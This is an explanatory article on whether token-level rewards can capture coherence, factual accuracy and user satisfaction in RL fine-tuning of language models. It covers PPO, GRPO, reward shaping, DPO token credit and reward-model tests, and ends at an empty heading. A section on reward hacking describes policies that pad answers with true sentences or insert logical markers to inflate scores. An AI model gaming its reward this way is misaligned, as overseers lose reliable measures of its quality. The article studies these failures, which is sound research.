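# Can token-level rewards capture coherence, factual accuracy and user satisfaction in the RL fine-tuning of language models?

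## How language models are rewarded, per token and per response

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a large amount of text and, usually, to imitate example answers. RL helps where good examples are scarce. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that people can choose between two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

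*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups rewards by three sources. Developers can train a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. They can also write a rule, such as a check that the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one, or use another language model as a judge. Most such systems give one score to a finished response, but a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and some other methods score each token. Readers judge coherence, factual accuracy and their own satisfaction over a whole response or conversation, so researchers disagree about whether scores for individual steps or tokens can capture these qualities.

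### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Researchers describe text generation as a Markov decision process, a chain of choices in which each choice depends only on the present state. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model, which gives each possible next token a probability. Each token the model produces is added to the state, until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Every earlier token earns a reward of zero, and the end token earns R, the score of the finished response.

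Nearly all training systems give later rewards the same weight as earlier ones, so the token rewards add up to exactly R. Formally, then, a response-level reward is a token-level reward with a single non-zero entry. Developers usually add a penalty at each token for drifting away from the starting model, which Murphy explains as a guard against overfitting to the reward. This penalty is dense, but it measures distance from the starting model and does not directly measure the quality of the text.

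Training has to spread a single number, R, over every token in a response. The hard part is credit assignment, which means deciding how much each token contributed to R. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives lengths of around 500 tokens for easy maths solutions and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition solutions. Runs in which a model uses tools over many turns routinely pass 100,000 tokens.

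### From one number to every token

The algorithms compute an advantage, which is how much better or worse a token or response did than expected. *DRACO* (2026) explains that the advantage multiplies the training update for a token, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero produces no update.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, takes its expectation from a value function. This is a second network, also called the critic, that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. In the simplest form, the advantage of token t is

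Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction just before the token. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V is an estimate of the probability of success. Suppose a response turns out right, and one token lifts V from 0.3 to 0.9. That token has an advantage of 0.7 and the next one has only 0.1. The gap of 0.6 is exactly the rise in V, and this is how PPO separates a decisive token from a routine one.

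Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, drops the critic. Murphy gives the reason: learning a critic alongside the policy doubles the time and memory. Instead, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, often about eight, and response i gets

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

on every one of its tokens. If one response out of four is right, each of its tokens gets +1.73, and each token of the three wrong responses gets −0.58. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the consequence as a theorem: the credit ranks responses against one another but cannot rank the tokens within one. When a response succeeds because of a single good step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the preamble and the filler just as strongly.

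How well PPO distinguishes between tokens depends on its critic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested critics on maths solutions. They cut each solution at fixed points, had the policy finish it repeatedly from each point, and measured how often it succeeded. From one point to the next, the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the measured success rate 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one solution, the policy followed a correct step with a false claim that an equation had only one solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

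A redesigned critic did only slightly better in a controlled comparison, at 52.7% against 50.7%, but training with it raised average maths scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO on two models. Finer credit assignment may therefore be useful even when it is barely better than chance. However, the redesign also changed the critic's loss function, so the gain may not come from finer credit assignment alone. VinePPO, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, avoids the critic by running repeated completions from intermediate points during training, which requires extra sampling.

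### Three numbers with one name

The phrase "token-level reward" covers three different numbers, and much of the dispute comes from mixing them.

One kind of token-level reward is a local score, which a judge or detector gives a token based on its context. In the scheme from *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a positive token gets +1, a negative token −1 and a neutral token 0. Local scores add new information to training because the judge or detector has examined the token itself.

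Another kind of token-level reward is a share of a response-level reward. In reward redistribution, a judge scores only the whole response, and a rule then divides that score among its parts. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) gives each sentence a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, so the sentence rewards add up to the response-level reward R. It then uses the weights to scale the updates of individual tokens. The division adds no new judgement of quality. Because no weight is negative, a bad sentence in a high-scoring response can get a small share of the reward but can't be penalised.

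The last is an advantage estimate, as in PPO and GRPO. It depends on what the policy usually writes as well as on the text itself. If the policy always writes a certain date correctly, a detector gives the date +1 every time, but the date's true advantage is close to zero because the outcome is no better than expected.

Working methods combine the per-token and per-response approaches. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) derives token scores from a process reward model (PRM) and adds them to GRPO's advantage with an adjustable weight. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) handles several rewards at once, shifting each reward's advantage towards the tokens it concerns while keeping the response's total credit unchanged. Adding PRM scores changes what the policy learns to maximise, whereas shifting an advantage mainly changes how credit for the existing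 reward is divided among tokens.

Zhang warns against collapsing such quantities into one unspecified scalar called "credit", and treats critics, PRMs and judges as proxies until they are calibrated, for instance against what happens when the policy continues from the point being scored. The distinction matters for global properties such as coherence. A share of R can reflect the coherence of a whole answer because the judge who set R could read all of it, whereas a detector's local score can reflect coherence only within the text the detector sees. Proofs about redistributing a reward without changing the best policy therefore do not justify a detector's local scores.

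### Where the faults sit

A response is coherent when its statements agree, its references point to something, and each part bears on the question. It is factually accurate when its claims are true and do not mislead the reader. Faithfulness is narrower and means agreement with the documents the model was given. User satisfaction is the user's own judgment of whether the response or conversation served them. None of the three can be judged by looking at each part separately, but each has components, some far more local than others.

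| Fault | Where it sits | What a scorer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or name | A few neighbouring tokens | The claim and a source of facts |
| Contradiction | A relation between two places | Both places |
| Omission | No token | The prompt and the finished response |
| Dissatisfied user | Partly outside the text | What happened afterwards |

A wrong date is the easiest case for token-level rewards, but even there the token is an awkward unit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that "2024" can take one to four tokens, depending on how the system splits text, and that the later pieces of a word follow almost automatically from the first. The error therefore lies in the short span as a whole rather than in individual tokens. Researchers usually measure accuracy by checking minimal statements, called claims, one by one and reporting factual precision, the share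 of claims that the evidence supports.

An omission is much harder to detect. A user might ask how many minutes to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model might answer: "An egg cooks from the outside in, so the white sets before the yolk. A soft yolk has thickened but still runs. Very fresh eggs are harder to peel than older ones. Cold water stops the cooking." Every sentence is true and reads well, but none gives the number of minutes. A detector that gives +1 for each true sentence scores this answer 4 and "About six minutes" 1. Averaging instead of adding only produces a tie, because both answers have 100% factual precision.

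A judge who reads the question and both answers would prefer the short one. If that judge scores the long answer 0 and the short one 1, GRPO assigns −1 to every token of the long answer. The ranking is right, but the penalty falls on four sentences that contain no error. Only the end token could reasonably receive the penalty, since the model could have supplied the missing figure at any point before it stopped. But a scorer has to read the prompt and the entire answer to penalize the end token correctly, so it is still making a response-level judgement.

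Suppose the answer instead read, "Lower the egg into boiling water. Leave it there for six minutes. Start the egg in cold water so that the shell does not crack. Cool it before peeling." Cooks use both methods, so neither instruction is wrong by itself, but the first and third sentences contradict each other. A scorer that sees the earlier text can penalize the third sentence as it appears, which a scorer that judges each sentence separately can't do. But the third sentence may be the wrong one to penalize, since changing the first would have fixed the answer equally well. Contradictions between plain factual claims are easier to handle than those in recipes, plans and stories, because at least one of the claims is false and a fact-checker could in principle find it.

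A response can be judged for user satisfaction only after the user has read it, and the same text can please one user and annoy another whose needs differ. For longer interactions, Zhang describes a second decision process in which each action is a whole turn, the next state depends on an environment outside the model, and part of that state is hidden. A conversation with a user fits this description well, so any score a token receives when it is generated is a prediction of the user's later judgment.

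### Reward hacking, and the argument over dense rewards

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it stands for, or while harming that quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between a true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy used in training. The paper links reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For coding tasks, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts a solution as a hack when it scores high on the tests used in training and low on a trusted test suite kept out of training. In the egg example, a policy rewarded for each true sentence could raise its reward by adding more true sentences about eggs. Documented cases involve both step-level and response-level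 rewards.

The argument for dense rewards, which arrive at many tokens or steps, is that they speed up learning and penalize the ones that caused an error. Yang and colleagues say that a single final reward gives a weak signal and can lead a model to right answers for the wrong reasons. The problem gets worse as runs get longer. Zhang observes that in a long run with tools, one wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

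Fine-grained rewards are hard to get right, however. Someone has to specify what a good step looks like, which takes expertise and careful annotation. Ji and colleagues note that most preference data compare whole responses, so token labels are scarce and researchers have to approximate them. Murphy adds that a PRM is typically harder to learn than a model that scores only the outcome. Each extra reward also gives the policy something more to exploit. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that inserts transition words and logical markers to imitate rigorous reasoning. They credit sparse rewards with leaving room for solutions that no designer foresaw, such as Move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program.

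These objections matter most for local scores. In the simple PPO formula, a poor critic makes learning noisier but does not change what the policy is trained towards. Han and Hu show that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline is independent of the response it is compared with, and a critic that has seen only the text before a token meets the same condition for that token. Dividing a response's reward badly can do more damage by crediting the wrong sentences, but the total still comes from a judgement of the whole response. With local scores, each piece is judged separately, that judgement may be wrong, and the policy can earn the reward for the piece even if the whole answer does not improve.

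## What theory says a token-level reward can express

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, so the reward for a token can depend on everything written before it. Any response-level reward therefore has an equivalent set of token-level rewards, which add up to the same score apart from a constant fixed by the prompt. This holds for coherence and factual accuracy as well as for correct answers in maths. The conversion takes one line of algebra, but it is harder to find token rewards that identify the tokens responsible for the score, which usually requires predicting how an unfinished text will end.

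### From one score to a reward for every token

Take a function V that gives a number to every text, finished or unfinished, and that equals R on a finished response. Pay each token the change in V that it brings about:

reward of a token = V(text after the token) − V(text before the token)

The text after one token is the text before the next, so in the sum over a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This telescoping sum leaves only R − V(prompt). Because V(prompt) depends only on the prompt, two responses to the same prompt differ in total reward by exactly the difference in R.

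The algebra works for any V, but V should be the value function, which PPO's critic estimates, for the individual rewards to be informative. Each token's reward is then its advantage, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and unfinished text earns nothing. The change in V is zero when averaged over the tokens the policy might have written.

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to an ordinary reward model by reading its score after every token instead of only at the end. Each token's reward is the change in that score, so the rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. In one example, a response to the question of whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse begins with "Yes", and that word gets the largest reward because it raises the score most. *RED* needs no extra labels or training,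 but its usefulness depends on whether a reward model trained on finished responses gives sensible scores to unfinished ones.

### The same sentence with opposite rewards

Suppose a user asks about a museum, and a judge gives an answer 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it contradicts itself. The judge does not check the real opening hours. The policy might write either of these answers:

- "The museum stands by the river. It is open every day. It is closed on Mondays."
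- "The museum stands by the river. It is open from Tuesday to Sunday. It is closed on Mondays."

| Text so far | V, "every day" answer | Reward | V, "Tuesday to Sunday" answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.6 | | 0.6 | |
| After sentence 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After sentence 2 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| After sentence 3 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Total | | −0.6 | | +0.4 |

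V is the policy's chance of finishing with a consistent answer. It stays at 0.6 after the remark about the river. After "open every day", nine completions out of ten are consistent, so V rises to 0.9. After "Tuesday to Sunday", the policy goes on to recommend a Monday visit half the time, so V drops to 0.5. Suppose the policy writes "every day" a quarter of the time and "Tuesday to Sunday" otherwise. The average value after the second sentence is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before it, so the average reward for that sentence is zero.

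The closing sentence is identical in both answers, but its reward is −0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. The total rewards differ by 1, as do the judge's scores. The failed answer also contains a sentence with a positive reward, because "open every day" made a consistent ending more likely. Non-negative weights like those in *S2T-RLHF* can't give part of a failed answer positive credit in this way. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) applies such weights to one advantage for the whole response, so if that advantage is negative, no token can get positive credit.

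V can instead be 1 while the text contains no contradiction and 0 once it contains one, which requires no forecast. The closing sentence of the "every day" answer then gets −1, and every other sentence in both answers gets 0. These rewards rank the answers correctly, and a scorer that has read the earlier text can compute each one as soon as the sentence is written. Forecasting would also reward earlier sentences that made a contradiction less likely and penalize those that made one more likely. Omissions can't be scored this early without a forecast, because an omission becomes certain only when the policy stops.

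### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

This construction is a case of potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. Their solution uses a potential Φ, which is a number attached to each state:

extra reward = γΦ(state after) − Φ(state before)

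The discount γ sets the weight of later rewards and is 1 here, so the extra rewards over a whole response add up to Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt). The policy can't affect Φ(prompt), so that term doesn't change which policy is best. Φ(finished response) could change it unless it is the same for every response, so it is usually set to zero. To recover the token rewards above, a designer puts R on the end token, uses V as the potential of every unfinished text, and gives finished responses a potential of zero. The end token then gets R − V(text before it).

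Ignoring the condition on finished responses changes the task. If the potential is a fluency score and the designer leaves it in place at the end of the response, the policy maximises R plus fluency. Leaving aside the constant for the prompt, a consistent answer (R = 1) with a fluency score of 0.5 totals 1.5, while a contradictory answer (R = 0) with a fluency score of 2 totals 2.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary, in the sense that adding any other reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. Ng and colleagues traced some bugs in shaping to extra rewards without a potential. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for every step towards a goal, and no penalty for steps away from it, can increase its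 total reward by going round in circles. With a potential, a round trip ends at the same Φ and adds no reward. Text can't return to an earlier state because it only gets longer, but a policy given a fixed bonus for each true sentence can still increase its reward by padding. If the rewards are exact value differences, a sentence that leaves the chance of success unchanged gets zero reward.

Shaping is unusually general in text generation, because a given text can be reached only by writing its tokens in order. If two token-level rewards depend only on the text so far, and each finished response has the same total under both, then the difference between their running totals is a potential that is zero at the prompt and at the end. The two rewards therefore have the same best policy.

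This argument does not cover methods that use the finished response to divide R among its tokens. In these methods, an early token's share depends on later tokens. An algorithm that credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward will miss how later tokens change earlier shares.

Shaping also adds no new goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-value estimates include the potential. A good potential therefore helps in the same way that good initial estimates do.

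*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a more general condition that applies to step-level rewards of any form. Maximising the total step reward is safe if, at every point, each action that is best for the step rewards is also best for the final outcome. A tie for best can break the condition if one of the tied actions leads to a worse outcome. In the paper's experiments, models trained on outcome rewards and on step rewards learned different decision rules. Bringing the step rewards closer to the outcome's ranking of actions shifted the models' decisions accordingly.

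### Drift from the starting model

The penalty for drifting away from the starting model shows that a quantity defined on whole responses can split exactly over tokens. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses the policy writes, of

log [probability of the response under the policy / probability under the starting model]

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the text before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per token. Suppose the policy gives the tokens of a two-token response probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, while the starting model gives them 0.2 and 0.5. The response is three times as likely under the policy (0.30) as under the starting model (0.10). The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, all of which comes from the first token, since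 both models give the second token the same probability.

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related measure called the sequential KL divergence. At each position in a response, it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, then adds up the results. The method uses this sum to control drift token by token.

Each KL term is easy to compute because it depends only on two sets of probabilities that are available when the policy writes the token. For most qualities of a response, no comparable signal is available until the response ends. The reward for these qualities can still be split exactly across tokens, but computing the split requires estimating V.

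### Token credit in preference training

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model. Each comparison judges whole responses. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that the best policy for such preferences nevertheless contains a reward for every token:

β log [π*(token) / π_ref(token)] = r(token) + V*(text after) − V*(text before)

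Here π* is the best policy, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. r is the token reward that underlies people's preferences, and V* is the future reward under the best policy, net of the penalty. The right-hand side is r with potential-based shaping. If people judge only the finished response, r is zero until the end token, and every earlier token gets only the change in V*. The right-hand side sums to R − V*(prompt) over a response, where R is the response's total reward. V*(prompt) cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

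The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two total rewards. With totals of 2 and 1, for example, people prefer the first response 73% of the time. The theorem also assumes that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end, and that no reward follows the end token, so V* is zero there. Under these conditions, the log-ratio form can represent any token-level reward, up to shaping.

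However, the equation describes the exact optimum, which training on a finite set of comparisons only approximates. Rafailov and colleagues say the training data determine how close the learned credit comes to the true credit.

Their evidence that the learned credit is useful is qualitative. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a user was offered a salary of 38,000 for an entry-level job. They altered a correct summary to say that the offer was 250,000 for a management position. The token rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. These are local factual errors, so the example does not show that the learned credit can locate a contradiction or an omission.

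A second experiment suggests that the learned credit is only approximate. In theory, searching for the most probable response under the best policy is the same as searching for the one with the highest reward net of the penalty. Keeping five candidate continuations during generation instead of one raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became very long and GPT-4 preferred them less often. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

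### What a narrow view rules out

The results so far assume a scorer whose input includes everything up to the token. Suppose instead that the scorer takes one sentence at a time, and that the museum answer ends with either "It is closed on Mondays" or "Monday is the quietest day to visit". Let the two middle sentences have scores a ("every day") and b ("Tuesday to Sunday"), and the two closing sentences have scores c ("closed") and d ("quietest").

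The consistent answers total a + d and b + c, and the contradictory ones total a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the two consistent answers can't both score higher than the two contradictory ones, whatever numbers the scorer uses. A window that covers both sentences solves the problem, but the problem returns when the sentences are too far apart to fit in one window.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this limit. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action but not on the history that led there. The paper defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). For each definition, it gives a task that no Markov reward can express.

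In one example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep moving that way, and the state records only its position. In another, the agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal, as in the museum example. Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small environments and found that some were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to express three ways of ranking policies.

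These limits don't apply within a single response if the scorer reads all of the text so far, because the state then contains the history. Li and colleagues call the rewards in *RED* non-Markovian because each depends on the scores before and after its token. But the text with the token added includes the text before it, so the reward still depends only on the state and the token.

Token-level rewards are still limited for qualities that span separate conversations. Suppose a developer wants a model to use either British or American spelling, as long as it uses the same one with everybody. A reward computed within each conversation can't express this. If always using British spelling and always using American spelling are both optimal, so is a policy that uses British in some conversations and American in others. Response-level rewards have the same problem, because it comes from scoring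 each conversation separately rather than from how finely the reward is divided.

Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards that depend on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length. But for agents that use tools, Wu and colleagues warn that a score based only on the latest result can leave out earlier evidence that changes which action is best.

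### Credit changes as the policy learns

V depends on the policy that will finish the text, so the right token rewards change during training. The policy in the earlier example writes "every day" a quarter of the time and "Tuesday to Sunday" otherwise. If training stops it from ever recommending a Monday visit after "Tuesday to Sunday", and changes nothing else, V after that sentence rises from 0.5 to 1, and V before it rises from 0.6 to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.975.

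The reward for "Tuesday to Sunday" has risen from −0.1 to +0.025, while the reward for "Open every day" has fallen from +0.3 to −0.075. The reward for the closing sentence after "Tuesday to Sunday" has dropped from 0.5 to 0. These rewards changed even though the sentences and the judge stayed the same, so a fixed set of token labels can't reflect such changes.

Methods also differ in which policy's V they use. PPO estimates V for the current policy. Rafailov and colleagues use the best policy's V, while Zeng and colleagues use the starting model's. All of these choices give the same difference in total reward between two responses to a prompt, but they can give a single token different rewards.

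Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step-level reward without changing the best policy. An outdated V is therefore safe in principle, as long as the training algorithm maximises the total reward. They also proved that this does not hold for the Q-function, the expected final reward after an action. Some process reward models learn the Q-function, for instance by measuring how often completions from a step reach the right answer.

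Q-values are a problem as rewards because they measure the level of expected reward, whereas advantages measure the change in it. If the museum policy earns V after each sentence instead of the change in V, the "Tuesday to Sunday" answer earns 0.6 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.1 and the "every day" answer earns 0.6 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.5. But with one harmless sentence inserted before the contradiction, the "every day" answer earns 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 2.4, more than the answer that doesn't contradict itself. In a counterexample by Jia and colleagues, a policy that maximises Q-values falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

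### How errors in V enter the credit

Nobody knows V exactly, so training uses an estimate. Suppose a critic estimates V after "open every day" as 0.2 when the true value is 0.9. The rewards become 0, −0.4 and −0.2 instead of 0, +0.3 and −0.9. They still add up to −0.6, but the larger penalty now falls on the sentence before the contradiction.

How much harm this does depends on the training algorithm. The simple PPO formula credits each token with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, which equals R minus the estimated V before the token. Errors in V then only add noise. In the example, a consistent closing sentence would get +0.8 and the contradictory one −0.2, which preserves the true gap of 1.

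The algorithm can also credit a token using only its own reward. This removes the noise from later tokens, but every error in V directly affects the credit. PPO usually combines the two approaches.

Jia and colleagues bound how much final performance can drop when developers use an estimated advantage as the reward. The possible loss grows with the estimation error and the number of steps, and it is larger when the policy can reach states that were rare in the data used for the estimate.

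### Whether step-level labels are necessary

Since step-level labels are costly, it matters whether response-level scores contain enough information to replace them. Jia and colleagues studied a fixed dataset in which every sequence of steps comes with only its total reward. They fit a step-level reward function by choosing the one whose totals best match the recorded totals, then use it to fill in the missing step rewards. For any policy, the error in estimated performance is at most of the order of

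H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded sequences, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the new policy visits any state and action more often than the policy that produced the data. The bound assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. Up to factors that grow polynomially with H, learning from totals then needs no more data than learning from step labels.

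This is surprising because errors in step rewards could cancel. If a fitted function overrated one step and underrated the next by the same amount, the total would still be correct. But when many different sequences pass through the same state, the errors before and after it would have to cancel in every combination. Large variation in the errors on either side would make some totals wrong, so a function that fits the totals well can't have such variation around any state that appears often in the data.

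The argument is much weaker for language models. A state in text generation contains all of the text so far, so different texts never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses in this case. If the new policy makes each of 500 tokens in a response 1% more likely than the old policy did, the coverage coefficient C is at least 1.01 to the power of 500, or about 145. At 5% per token, it is at least about 40 billion. The comparison with step labels still holds formally, because the theory requires the same coverage for both, but the guarantee is too loose to be used to estimate how much data a developer needs.

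Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from limitations of the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the total rewards. Their theorem assumes that the step labels are components of the total reward. It doesn't cover the case where a human marks a flawed step in a solution with the right final answer, because that label adds information that a check of the answer misses.

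The data are also collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that gather their own data and proves an exponential gap between outcome and step-level feedback. It also gives a simpler and more efficient algorithm for environments where each action has only one possible result. This condition holds for writing a single response but not for a conversation with a user.

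### When logs can't settle the sign of credit

In a survey, Zhang defines the credit of an action as the difference it makes to the final reward compared with a stated alternative, with the same state beforehand and the same process afterwards. Zhang proves that if something outside the text affects the outcome, even unlimited records of text, actions and rewards can leave the sign of this difference undetermined.

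The proof uses a hidden fair coin that determines which of two actions the policy takes. The recorded text is always the same, and the reward is always 1. For example, suppose an assistant gives brief answers to users who once asked for brevity and long answers to everyone else. The two groups are equally large, every user is satisfied, and the earlier request isn't in the log.

In one possible world, users who asked for brevity dislike long answers, and the others are happy with either length. Brief answers would then satisfy everyone and long answers only half of users, so brevity has a credit of +½. In another, users who asked for brevity are happy with either length, and the others dislike brief answers, so the credit is −½. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no method that uses only the logs can tell them apart.

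Zhang also proves that an experiment can identify credit. The experimenter restores the same state, tries both actions, continues in the same way after each, and compares the average rewards. This is practical within a single response, because the experimenter can generate repeated completions from a chosen point. Zhang warns that feeding the text back in does not exactly restore the model's internal state, so the experimenter needs repeated runs to measure the resulting noise. But nobody can return a real user to the state they were in before reading an answer. A developer could randomise answers across many users to estimate average effects, but may not be able to tell from ordinary deployment logs which part of a conversation satisfied a particular user.

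## Tests of whether reward models can judge an unfinished response

To split a response's score exactly across its tokens, a scorer has to predict at every point how the finished text will score. *RED* uses an ordinary reward model's output after each token as this prediction. Researchers can check such predictions without training a policy by cutting short responses of known quality and comparing the scorer's output at that point with the verdict on the full response. Other tests check whether a scorer can find where a response goes wrong.

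### Scores halfway through a response

An ordinary reward model can output a number after every token, but standard training uses only the last one. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) measured how useful the earlier numbers are. Nikulkov trained reward models of several sizes on about 80,000 public preference pairs, holding back a tenth for testing.

Given both full responses, the ordinary models picked the preferred one 84–94% of the time. Given only the first half of each, they picked it 48–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If *RED* used one of the weaker models, its token rewards would still add up to a sensible total, but those in the first half would give almost no information about which response was better.

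Nikulkov's remedy is called temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM). It keeps the usual training and adds two penalties. If rₖ is the score after token k and r_K is the score at the end token, the first penalty is

sum over k of (rₖ − r_K)²

Responses that begin the same way can end with different scores, so no single rₖ can match them all. The mean of those scores has the smallest average squared error. For example, if half the continuations of an opening end with a score of 2 and half with a score of 0, scoring the opening 1 gives an average squared error of 1, while scoring it 0 or 2 gives an average squared error of 2. The penalty therefore pushes rₖ towards the expected final score, which is the value function V with R replaced by the reward model's final score.

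The second penalty compares neighbouring scores:

sum over k of (rₖ₋₁ − rₖ)²

By the same reasoning, the best rₖ₋₁ is the expected value of rₖ. Just before the end token, this is the expected final score. One token earlier, it is the expectation of that expectation, which is also the expected final score, and the same holds for every earlier token. For both penalties, training holds the later score fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise, it could reduce the first penalty by moving the final score towards the earlier scores. The two penalties have the same form as the two standard ways of training a critic.

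Nikulkov also compared TCRM with implicit PRMs, which are trained like DPO policies and use the resulting log-ratios as token rewards. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each scorer picked the preferred response.

| Base model | Ordinary: full / half | TCRM: full / half | Implicit PRM: full / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 84.2 / 63.5 | 78.2 / 73.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 86.5 / 57.6 | 79.8 / 75.3 |
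| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 89.7 / 78.1 | 83.3 / 78.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 | 83.0 / 77.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 93.6 / 88.7 | 83.4 / 79.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 93.6 / 88.9 | 82.6 / 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 92.5 / 84.7 | 84.4 / 79.8 |

TCRM raised accuracy on half-responses to as much as 88.9% and left accuracy on full responses almost unchanged. Implicit PRMs did better than TCRM on half-responses with the smallest models, but they never reached 80% on half-responses and fell 6–11 points below the ordinary reward model on full ones. Nikulkov also trained the implicit PRMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

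The halfway score is a forecast of the reward model's own final score, including any mistakes in it, and the preferred responses in a dataset may share a style that is recognisable from the first lines. A halfway accuracy of 88.9% therefore does not mean that the first half usually determines whether a response is accurate or coherent. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, a TCRM model scored 84.6% on half-responses from the dataset it was trained on, but 71.1% and 58.0% on two others. Its accuracy on full responses also fell, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%, so halfway scores seem to lose about as much accuracy on other datasets as final scores do.

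The intermediate scores are also only approximately expected values of the final score. If they were exact, the final score minus an intermediate score would be uncorrelated with the intermediate score. Nikulkov found a positive correlation instead. When an intermediate score is high, the final score tends to be higher still, so the intermediate scores vary too little with the text so far.

The forecasting error shrinks as the response goes on but does not reach zero before the end token, where the score often jumps. Nikulkov attributes this to the fact that a response can add right or wrong information until it stops. For rejected responses, the error falls quickly at first and then slowly. Nikulkov thinks it falls quickly because some responses make false statements near the start, then slowly because missing information becomes clear only as a response nears its end without supplying it.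 The egg answer that never gives the number of minutes would be an example of missing information.

Single examples show how the token scores behave when they work. Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored an answer that contained 10 in place of 8. The ordinary reward model's scores fluctuated throughout, while the TCRM score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. The TCRM score also dropped when another answer continued to an eleventh number. That number was correct in the sequence, so the score must depend on the request to penalise it. When the question was the capital of Italy, "Rome" scored higher than "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". A reward of +1 for each true statement would have favoured the longer answer.

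### Finding the first wrong step

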